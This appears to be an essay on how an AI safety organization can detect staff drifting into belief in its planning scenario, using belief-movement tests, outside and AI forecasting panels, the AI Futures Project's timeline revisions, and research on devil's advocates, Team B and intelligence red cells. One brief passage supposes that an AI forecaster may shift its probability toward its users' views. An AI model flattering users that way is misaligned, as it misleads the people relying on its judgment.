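In the earlier indicator example, someone with a 20% credence had a 46% chance of seeing the indicator occur and going to about 30%, and a 54% chance of not seeing it and going to 11%. The expected squared change is 0.0093, which is also how much their uncertainty falls on average, from 0.16 to 0.1507. But if the indicator occurs, their uncertainty rises to 0.21, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 20% is. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make its forecasts less uncertain. The reply was that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily go up.

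The test compares averages, so it needs many series. One person's rise from 20% to 60% proves almost nothing, because a rational forecaster responding to honest evidence can go from 20% to 60% up to a third of the time. (If this happened more often, their expected future credence would be above 20% even if it fell to zero in every other case.) By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a single series starting at 20% would need a total movement of 3.2, or twenty swings between 20% and 60%, before anyone could reject rationality with 95% confidence. Their tighter bounds still require a lot of swinging back and forth.

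Scenario capture would probably happen gradually. Suppose someone goes from 20% to 80% in twelve steps of 5 points. Their movement is 12 × 0.05² = 0.03, and their uncertainty is 0.16 at both ends, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by only 0.03. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at catching drift towards one particular outcome, and that nobody can reject rationality from a single series of very small changes.

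Pooling the staff's answers doesn't help much. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their standard version of the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. Ten people who each change their answer by 5 percentage points every quarter would produce a movement of 0.1 a year, so reaching 3 would take 30 years. Their changes would also be far from independent, because they would be reacting to the same news.

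Random error in the reported probabilities also adds movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, gives the added amount as twice the variance of the error per step. With 5-point errors, the twelve steps from 20% to 80% would gain 0.06 of movement, twice as much as the drift produced. Augenblick and Rabin found that small errors usually do little harm, but their tournament data contained much larger changes of mind than these.

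Even keen forecasters fail the test slightly. In data from the Good Judgment Project, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 events, and their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, given how much their uncertainty fell. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for individual sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing.

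A second test uses regression to measure how well a starting belief predicts the change that follows. It comes from *Martingale Score* (2025), another study of language models. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, so people are becoming entrenched. But if everyone's credence rises by 10 points, the slope will be zero, and the rise will appear only in the average change. An organization worried about one scenario should therefore look at the average change first. A rise in the average isn't enough to infer unwarranted drift, because good news about AI capabilities would also raise everyone's credences.

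The size of people's changes doesn't show whether they are responding to evidence or drifting towards the planning scenario. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament and found that the best forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large revisions. Small updates were partly a sign of good first forecasts, which needed less correction, so telling staff to update in small steps wouldn't give them the same skill. Someone who moves 5 points towards the planning scenario twelve times in a row also makes frequent, small updates, so an organization that treats this pattern as a sign of good judgment may be rewarding drift.

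### When the staff changes

Turnover is the easiest cause to identify, as long as the organization has kept the answers by person. Suppose ten staff are at 20%, and over the next year the organization hires ten people at 60%. The average doubles to 40%, but averaging only the people who answered both times gives 20% and 20%, so the whole rise comes from hiring. (The median is even more fragile in a divided group. With one more hire at 60%, it would be 60%.)

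The following year the original ten might rise to 30% and the newcomers fall to 50%. The average would still be 40%, even though all twenty people had changed their estimates by 10 points. They may have learned from each other, or the newcomers may have found it socially awkward to say 60%. Their written reasons would help the organization tell which had happened.

New staff should answer the questionnaire on their first day, before they read the strategy. If their probabilities rise faster over the following year than those of staff who have been there for five years, the organization has a reason to examine what new staff read and hear. Departing staff should answer once more before they leave, because departures can change the average even if nobody changes their mind. Ten people who average 20% could include five at 10% and five at 30%, and if the five at 10% leave, the average will rise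 to 30%.

### Asking outsiders the same question

After the organization has accounted for staff turnover, it still has to separate evidence from drift, and an outside panel can help. Suppose the same staff go from 20% to 50% in a year, while outsiders who have the same public evidence and answer the same question go from 18% to 28%. The staff's estimate rose 20 points more than the panel's, and that difference still has to be explained.

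Comparing odds is slightly better than comparing percentage points, because the same evidence multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor. The panel's odds rose by a factor of 1.8. The same factor would have taken the staff from 20% to about 31%, which leaves 19 points of their increase unexplained. To justify those points, the staff would need additional evidence that favours short timelines by about 2.3 to one.

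Staff may have a good reason for changing their probabilities more than the panel did. They may know things about AI companies that aren't public, or they may have understood the public evidence better. If neither is true, the difference is drift, but the comparison alone can't establish that. The comparison works even if the two groups start far apart. A panel that began at 5% would do just as well, as long as it responds to news roughly as the staff should.

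That last condition is a weakness, because the superforecasters in Todd's comparison responded too slowly to AI progress. The organization should therefore log the panel's short-range AI forecasts alongside its own. If those forecasts have also responded too slowly, a 20-point gap is weaker evidence of drift.

The Forecasting Research Institute already polls experts and superforecasters about AI. In April and May 2026 it asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. That spring, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were around 2029 and 2033. Their milestone sounds harder, so the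 disagreement is even larger than the gap between the dates. An organization that wanted to use this panel should ask its staff the same question word for word, including the assumption about this century, and compare changes from one round to the next.

Outsiders' views may also be stubborn. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks gave participants several months to exchange arguments and try to persuade each other. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If months of organized argument move people so little, a staff whose credence rose by 30 points in a year should be able to say what moved it. (The participants were mostly strangers working online, though, and colleagues who share an office for years may influence each other more.)

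### AI forecasters as the outside panel

A small organization may not be able to recruit a panel, but it can put the same questions to an AI system on the day it asks staff. On short-range questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead in spring 2025 was about 20 points.

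An AI forecaster has some advantages over a human panel. Staff can run it many times and average the answers to reduce noise. They can also give it all the evidence they have, including confidential notes if they can do so securely. If it has all this evidence and its estimate still rises only from 18% to 28%, private evidence is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

When staff ask an AI model for its probability, they should leave their own probabilities and the strategy memo out of the prompt, since a model that tends to agree with its users might shift its answer toward them. When the developer replaces the model, the new version may give a different probability on the same evidence, and the organization would mistake the change for a response to news. Running both versions on the same documents for one round would reveal the difference.

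The Metaculus results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2031, since good short-range forecasters in the existential risk tournament didn't share a single view of long-range risks. AI systems have also learned from much of the same writing about AI timelines that the staff read, and their updates may be faulty too. *Martingale Score* was designed to measure whether a model's reasoning merely entrenches its first answer, and an organization can run its regression on a few hundred other questions before relying on a model for this one.

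### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

No AI safety organization seems to have published a full set of its staff's credences over time. The nearest thing is the AI Futures Project's record for two of its forecasters. Both helped write *AI 2027*, so the record could help show whether writing a scenario makes people believe it.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
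|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft of the scenario begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

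While they were writing AI 2027, Lifland's median moved seven years closer to 2027 and Kokotajlo's moved a year away from it. Lifland partly attributes the later part of his shift to an early version of the group's model and to better benchmark scores than he had expected. After publication, when their reputations were most tied to 2027, both moved their medians to later dates. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. This is some evidence against capture, at least the kind that makes people ignore findings that contradict their scenario.

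In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its timelines earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress than expected in AI's ability to code, including in METR's latest measurements. The update also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, but notes that many other researchers disagreed.

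Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be used on these medians because it requires probabilities. The two researchers prove that any series of expected values could be rational, because without knowing the range of possible outcomes nobody can tell which changes are too large. Another problem is that median dates move later as time passes without AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely at any time in the next ten years has a median five years away. After two years without it, the remaining eight years have a median four years away, a year later than before. An organization should therefore record the probability of arrival by each of several fixed dates, and can calculate medians from those.

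Newspapers had even more trouble with the dates. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which there is a 50% chance. They can be far apart because timeline forecasts have a long tail. For example, in August Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project objected to several similar stories because journalists had compared the group's old most likely year with a new figure that was closer to a median, which made the change look much larger than it was.

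Some had also credited Kokotajlo with Lifland's forecasts, because the group's website displayed Lifland's settings by default. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to about 2030, and that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. An organization can make the same mistakes with its own files if last year's memo gives the most likely year, this year's survey gives the median, and nobody checks whose numbers they were.

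The August update has a more direct warning about bias. Lifland and colleagues used three methods to forecast when AI would be able to replace software engineers. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the authors had chosen the inputs themselves, and they wrote in a footnote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of one method before setting his inputs for it.

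That simple version shows how much the choice can matter. It starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, which counts as a gain of 1. It assumes that this gain doubles every five months, and that AI can replace the programmers when it makes them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the answer is November 2027. With seven months, it is February 2029. A forecaster who already believes in one of these dates could find a defensible input that produces it. Staff who forecast with a model should write down their inputs and lock them before anyone runs it.

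### The November revisions

The group's largest recent forecast change came less than three months later, after METR estimated how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace even the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the authors now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

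The headline milestone had also changed, from replacing software engineers to replacing researchers. Kokotajlo's forecast for researchers, the harder milestone, had moved sharply earlier, to 2027. Anyone who compared that new forecast with his August median for engineers, November 2027, would conclude that little had changed.

Forecasters should change their minds when something their model gave a 4% chance happens, so a large revision doesn't by itself suggest capture. The better check is how other people responded to the same report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report* in Forethought's newsletter, also updated strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was speeding up research more than he had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but gone somewhat too far, and put the chance of a superhuman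 AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thought many people were only now responding to evidence they should have used months earlier. If so, their November jump was a late correction, and a record of their reasons would show it.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them on reflection. He argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that is better than experts at everything. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration, and he calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

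An organization with a few years of answers can check its own staff for that asymmetry. It can compare how far people moved after evidence for the planning scenario with how far they moved after evidence against it, ideally with an outsider deciding which was which. Kokotajlo and Lifland would probably do fairly well, since they moved their medians two to four years later during 2025 in response to disappointing evidence. Staff who raised their probabilities by 15 points after METR's report but didn't lower them during the slower months of 2025 would need to explain the difference. The organization can only make this comparison if it asked in both periods, which is the main reason to set the dates in advance rather than wait for exciting news.

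## Assigning people to argue for neglected scenarios

Repeated questionnaires can show that staff have become more confident in the planning scenario, but not whether their reasons are good. To test those reasons, an organization can have someone make the best case for a neglected scenario, then see whether staff can answer it. Experiments suggest that groups usually decide better with an assigned critic than without one, but that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees.

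### Four forms

- A *devil's advocate* attacks the prevailing view and doesn't have to offer a replacement.
- *Two teams with rival hypotheses* each make a full case from the same evidence. American intelligence agencies call this Team A/Team B, and business researchers call a similar method *dialectical inquiry*.
- A *standing red team* is a permanent unit that challenges one assessment after another.
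- A *"what if" exercise* starts from a surprising outcome and reasons back to how it could have come about, without asking how likely it is.

At the imaginary organization that plans for transformative AI within five years, a devil's advocate would look for flaws in the case for that timeline. If the organization used two teams instead, one would argue for 2031 and the other for, say, 2045. A "what if" exercise might begin, "It is 2045 and transformative AI has only just arrived. What took so long?" Staff can work on that question without conceding that the delay is likely, so the exercise is an easy first step for people who find the scenario hard to take seriously.

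Staff who spend a week imagining a 2045 scenario in detail for this exercise could come to believe it for no better reason than they had for believing the 2031 one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) cites two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Practitioners reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. That defence is fair only if people keep the two uses separate, and scenario capture is a failure to do so.

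### Experiments on assigned critics

Most of the experiments come from business schools. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), small groups analysed a business case and recommended a strategy. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest talked until they reached consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them higher for both the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups than for the consensus groups, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the process.

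Structured argument may work because it helps a group use what its members already know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either conflict method did better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Such a method would be useful to an organization where a few people have good doubts about the plan but have never been asked for them.

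Studies disagree about which method is better. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, tested 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions and took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, reused the 1986 design in a computerized business game, with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. However, spending more on research doesn't show that a group decided well, and only two groups of managers used each method. Participants also preferred the conflict methods to consensus, the reverse of the 1986 finding.

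Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people decided better with a devil's advocate than with an unchallenged expert recommendation, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies. Laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, and the field studies used working managers. Fjermestad also points out that leaders took part in the field cases but not in the laboratory experiments, so nobody knows how much of the success in the field came from the method.

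All this is decent evidence that a formal critic helps a group facing a new problem, but it is weaker evidence about scenario capture. The people in these experiments hadn't built careers on the answer or spent years planning around it. Judges also usually rated how sound their reasoning looked, because a business case has no outcome to check.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The business experiments compared assigned dissent with no dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know how assigned dissent compares with sincere dissent, and she describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much to award in an injury case. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages on their screens were scripted, and in some groups one supposed colleague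 argued for far more. Some participants took this to be the colleague's real opinion, while others read the same words knowing that the experimenter had asked the colleague to argue that position.

Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position.

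The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of a devil's advocate. In one version the group knew the advocate agreed with her argument, in another they knew she disagreed with it, and in the third they didn't know what she thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three versions. Surprisingly, the benefit disappeared once the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue her case, whether or not she believed it.

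Counting solutions is very different from measuring a forecast's accuracy, and the participants had known about the problem for less than a day. But a study of employees and managers gives the finding some support. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 of them into groups of three and studied whether they looked mainly for information that favoured the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group countered this bias better than a devil's advocate did.

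Nemeth's explanation is that there is little point in engaging with someone who is playing a part, because nobody can change their mind. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority gets its power from unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found something similar in 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand made better choices, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. Someone who sincerely expects transformative AI in 2045 could therefore improve a discussion of timelines even if that date is wrong.

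The findings about devil's advocates suggest that using one might make things worse for an organization that suspects its staff have come to believe a planning scenario. Staff who hear a case against short timelines and defeat it may become more confident in short timelines. That is reasonable if the case was the best anyone could make, but a mistake if the advocate argued it half-heartedly.

An organization can't order someone to sincerely hold a neglected view, but it can look for people who already do. It can hire people with longer timelines and try to keep them. Whoever stores the questionnaire answers can privately ask colleagues whose probabilities are far from the average whether they would like to explain why. The organization can also invite an outsider. Nemeth's example is the Catholic Church, which created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 and removed it in its traditional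 form in 1983. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make his case. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he improved its scrutiny of the evidence anyway, though nothing in the story shows this. Nemeth's results suggest asking all of these people for their own views, in their own words, and not calling them devil's advocates.

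Insiders who sincerely disagree with their colleagues take a risk by saying so. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, said at an event that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Red Team* that officers at a military headquarters work beside each other for 16 to 20 hours a day and find it very hard to challenge the people around them. He gives this as a reason for using a red team. Assigning the role protects the critic, because colleagues can't hold the argument against them, but it also lets colleagues dismiss the argument as part of the assignment. If someone sincerely disagrees and is willing to say so openly, the organization should probably use that person, and assign the role only when nobody will.

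### The dispute over structured techniques

Devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B are structured analytic techniques, which American agencies have promoted heavily since the Iraq failure. Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques worked. Nobody they interviewed in 2014 worked for an agency that routinely measured the techniques' use or effect on quality. The few relevant experiments were old, and their results were mixed. One from 2004 tested *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and concentrate on what counts against each. The technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence.

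To show what a proper review might look like, Artner and colleagues read three small samples of finished reports:

| Sample | Reports | Used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

Ten of the 18 reports used alternative scenarios, one used Team A/Team B, one used a "what if" exercise, and none used devil's advocacy, although analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them. Artner and colleagues judged that the 18 considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, but a report built on alternative scenarios does so almost by definition. They did not check whether any of the reports was more accurate.

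Analysts told RAND that the techniques took too much time. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, casts some doubt on that. He surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts under more time pressure were no less likely to use them, while those who had training or believed in the techniques' value were more likely to. Coulthart also evaluated 12 techniques using a sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and analysis of competing hypotheses.

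By 2023, after several more experiments, psychologists reviewing the evidence still found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but no longer for analysis of competing hypotheses. Coulthart's own work contained a hint of this, since he found that weighing evidence well mattered more than the technique's central idea of looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Practitioners often value the techniques anyway. Some of the disagreement is about what they are for, since a manager may be satisfied if readers can follow an analyst's reasoning, while a psychologist wants fewer errors.

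Devil's advocacy has better experimental support than the other techniques for challenging a favoured hypothesis, but it appeared in none of RAND's 63 reports. That support comes mainly from studies of business decisions and group discussion, so nobody has shown that devil's advocacy makes intelligence analysts more accurate, let alone people forecasting AI.

### Team B

The most famous use of rival teams in American intelligence shows how the challengers can go wrong. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a "competitive analysis" because it believed the annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too low. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but in 1976 his successor, George Bush, agreed to give outsiders the agencies' secret data and see whether they reached different conclusions.

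The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three outside teams. Two worked on technical questions, argued productively with the government's analysts and, in the committee's view, made a constructive contribution. The third, the one people now mean by "Team B", worked on Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), list Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present and note that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze.

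The team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and several of its specific estimates turned out to be much too high. Its report, CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. The team also suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a way of finding submarines without using sound, although it had no evidence that they had. CIA analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq's aluminium tubes a generation later, when they treated the innocent explanation as a cover story.

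The Senate committee criticized the procedure without trying to decide whose estimates were right. It found that the choice of members for the Soviet objectives team had "predetermined" the outcome, because they all came from one part of the range of opinion. The team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although it had agreed to write alternatives to the new one. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Details leaked to the press in a one-sided form. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes the Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff, who thought the team's ominous findings were hardly surprising given its assumptions.

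Three senators added separate views, and they disagreed about nearly everything. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied, in effect, that the team was meant to be one-sided. If the purpose was to find out why the estimates had missed the Soviet build-up, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 should have used people who doubted the "missile gap". Malcolm Wallop thought it absurd to judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was accurate. He had a point about earlier estimates, which had predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles. The Soviets went on to exceed that number.

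I find Moynihan's argument mostly convincing. An advocate is supposed to be one-sided, and Team B's defenders still think it diagnosed real faults. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report, with an introduction arguing that some of those faults, such as examining each weapons programme in isolation, persist in American analysis. But a good critique of someone's method doesn't make the critic's own numbers right, and readers soon mistook the advocate's case for an estimate. Nobody tested Team B's view of Soviet intentions over the next year or so, yet Moynihan observed, with approval, that in that time it had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

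An AI safety organization could repeat this mistake in either direction. A board member who thinks the staff are too alarmed could commission a team of like-minded sceptics, and a year later everyone might be planning for 2045 with as little justification as they had for 2031.

### The CIA's Red Cell

On 12 September 2001, the day after the 9/11 attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, decided to form a group of contrarian thinkers, according to a passage by Zenko that the blog Isegoria reproduces. His instructions were to "tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials feel uncomfortable. The next morning Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, and two senior analysts set up the Red Cell as a standing, semi-independent unit.

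A permanent unit can start work before anyone suspects a problem, whereas the 1975 exercise began with the advisory board's suspicions. Its members also have less reason to treat each case as their one chance to win. But colleagues may get used to the unit and stop taking its arguments seriously.

It is hard to say how well the Red Cell has worked, because there doesn't seem to be any public assessment of how often its papers were right or changed a decision. A teaching guide to Zenko's book, also from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a success. But bin Laden was in the compound, so the prevailing view was correct, and the most a critic could do was make officials surer they had considered the alternatives.

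The unit's present status is also unclear. When Zenko's book came out in 2015, the Council on Foreign Relations described it as still operating. The CIA reorganized in October 2025, but the change The Record covered in *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* concerned hacking, not alternative analysis.

### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose the imaginary organization wants to test its decision to plan for short timelines.

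The organization first has to choose a neglected scenario. The director probably shouldn't do this alone, because the director chose the planning scenario, and neither should whoever most wants to overturn it. The organization could privately ask everyone which scenario, among those they consider at least 10% likely, would make the current plan look worst. One good candidate might be that AI automates most AI research by 2029, but a shortage of chips and slow experiments hold progress back, so transformative AI arrives in the 2040s. This is a better test than "long timelines" in general, because it fits the recent evidence about research automation and still leads to a different outcome from the planning scenario.

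Two people, at least one of whom finds the scenario plausible, then spend a few weeks writing the case for it. They need access to everything the planners had, including confidential notes, or the planners can dismiss the result as uninformed. Team B had this access.

The finished case should argue for the scenario and not just against the plan. One CIA paper in RAND's sample used Team A/Team B, and Artner and colleagues complained that readers couldn't tell whether the two teams really disagreed, that the paper gave no indicators of which outcome was becoming more likely, and that it didn't spell out what each outcome would mean for the United States. So the people writing the case should state their own credence in the scenario, separately from the argument. They should list a few indicators and give each a probability under each scenario, so that these can go straight into the forecast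 log. They should also say which projects the organization ought to start or stop if they are right.

The planners have to reply in writing by a fixed date. They must accept each main argument, reject it with evidence, or say what evidence would settle the matter. This step is easy to leave out. From 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team of six or seven people who consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. Zenko recounts in another Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the team reported its findings but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. A written exchange also gives junior staff a fairer chance against senior colleagues than a debate does.

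Signs that a scenario has become a belief are most likely to appear in the planners' reply to the person assigned to argue against it. If the planners defend short timelines by citing last year's strategy memo, someone should trace the citation back to see whether it leads to evidence or to another memo. A person who has taken neither side, preferably from outside the organization, should judge whether the reply answers the argument.

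Before anyone reads the case, the organization should also decide what would count as changing the plan. It can use the staff's original calculation, which turned a 20% credence in the short scenario and sixfold stakes into 60% of the effort. If the case persuades the staff that 10% is closer, the same calculation gives the short scenario 40% of the effort (0.6 against 0.9). If they keep the 20% credence but conclude that their work would do only three times as much good in the short scenario, the share is 43%. The writers can therefore challenge the stakes as well as the dates, and succeeding at either would justify moving about a sixth to a fifth of the organization's effort. Adding an indicator to the log or a caveat to the strategy would also count as a smaller change, but discussing the case would not.

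Staff should give their credences privately before reading the case, after reading it, after reading the reply, and again two or three months later, when the effect of a well-told story has had time to fade. Most of these exercises should probably leave the plan roughly as it was, because most good plans can survive a good objection. But if four in a row change nothing, the organization should ask an outsider to read the four replies before it concludes that the plan is sound.

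## Israel's devil's advocate unit and the failure of 7 October 2023

Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, has had a permanent devil's advocate unit for about fifty years. Aman created it after a mistaken assumption led to a disastrous surprise. In September 2023, the head of the unit challenged another mistaken assumption. Ten days after his last presentation, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people.

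### "The conception" of 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973. Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had been relying on an assumption, which Israelis now call "the conception", that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a ground invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This implied that there would be no war for several years. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, describes how Aman explained away signs of war to fit this view. Aman also thought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wouldn't start a war he couldn't win, but he only needed one damaging enough to make Israel negotiate over Sinai.

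The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that Aman had ample warning and partly blamed the failure on Aman's dominance over other agencies. According to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), the commission recommended that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser and that the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, do more of their own analysis. Most of its recommendations did not last. Aman resisted them, and some ministers did not want the prime minister to gain so much power over intelligence.

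Hanauer and Connell also trace the devil's advocate unit to the commission. The unit did survive, perhaps because it sat inside Aman and took no power away from anyone. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "on the contrary", and its official name translates as the control or supervision department.

Three intelligence veterans published a history of the unit in 2023, Maarachot's *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"). In it, Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a former head of the unit, recalls that the unit was much worse at persuading than at analysing. The book also acknowledges that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubted the unit's worth. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Tel Aviv think tank INSS, highlights two of the book's findings. The unit's founding idea was "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which strained its relations with the analysts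 it criticized. Its effectiveness also rose and fell with how much the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit.

### Four challenges in a week

By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head, whom press reports do not name, described what he had done in a letter dated 3 December 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises it:

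- On 21 and 26 September he sent notes to decision-makers across the military and the government.
- On 26 September he also made his case at Aman's annual strategic assessment meeting.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly discussion in front of the head of Aman.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel, although the accepted view was that it wanted quiet in Gaza. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. Both trends were bad for Hamas, so it had a reason to act before they went further.

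He did not predict a mass invasion. Hanauer and Connell cite a news headline quoting him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A commander who accepted everything he said might have put more guards on the border, but would not have prepared for the force that came. His warning of "a confrontation soon" is also hard to score, since a few days of rocket fire would have made it true. This account of the warnings is his own, and he wrote it two months after the attack, though many people received the notes and could contradict him.

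### How officers explained the other warnings

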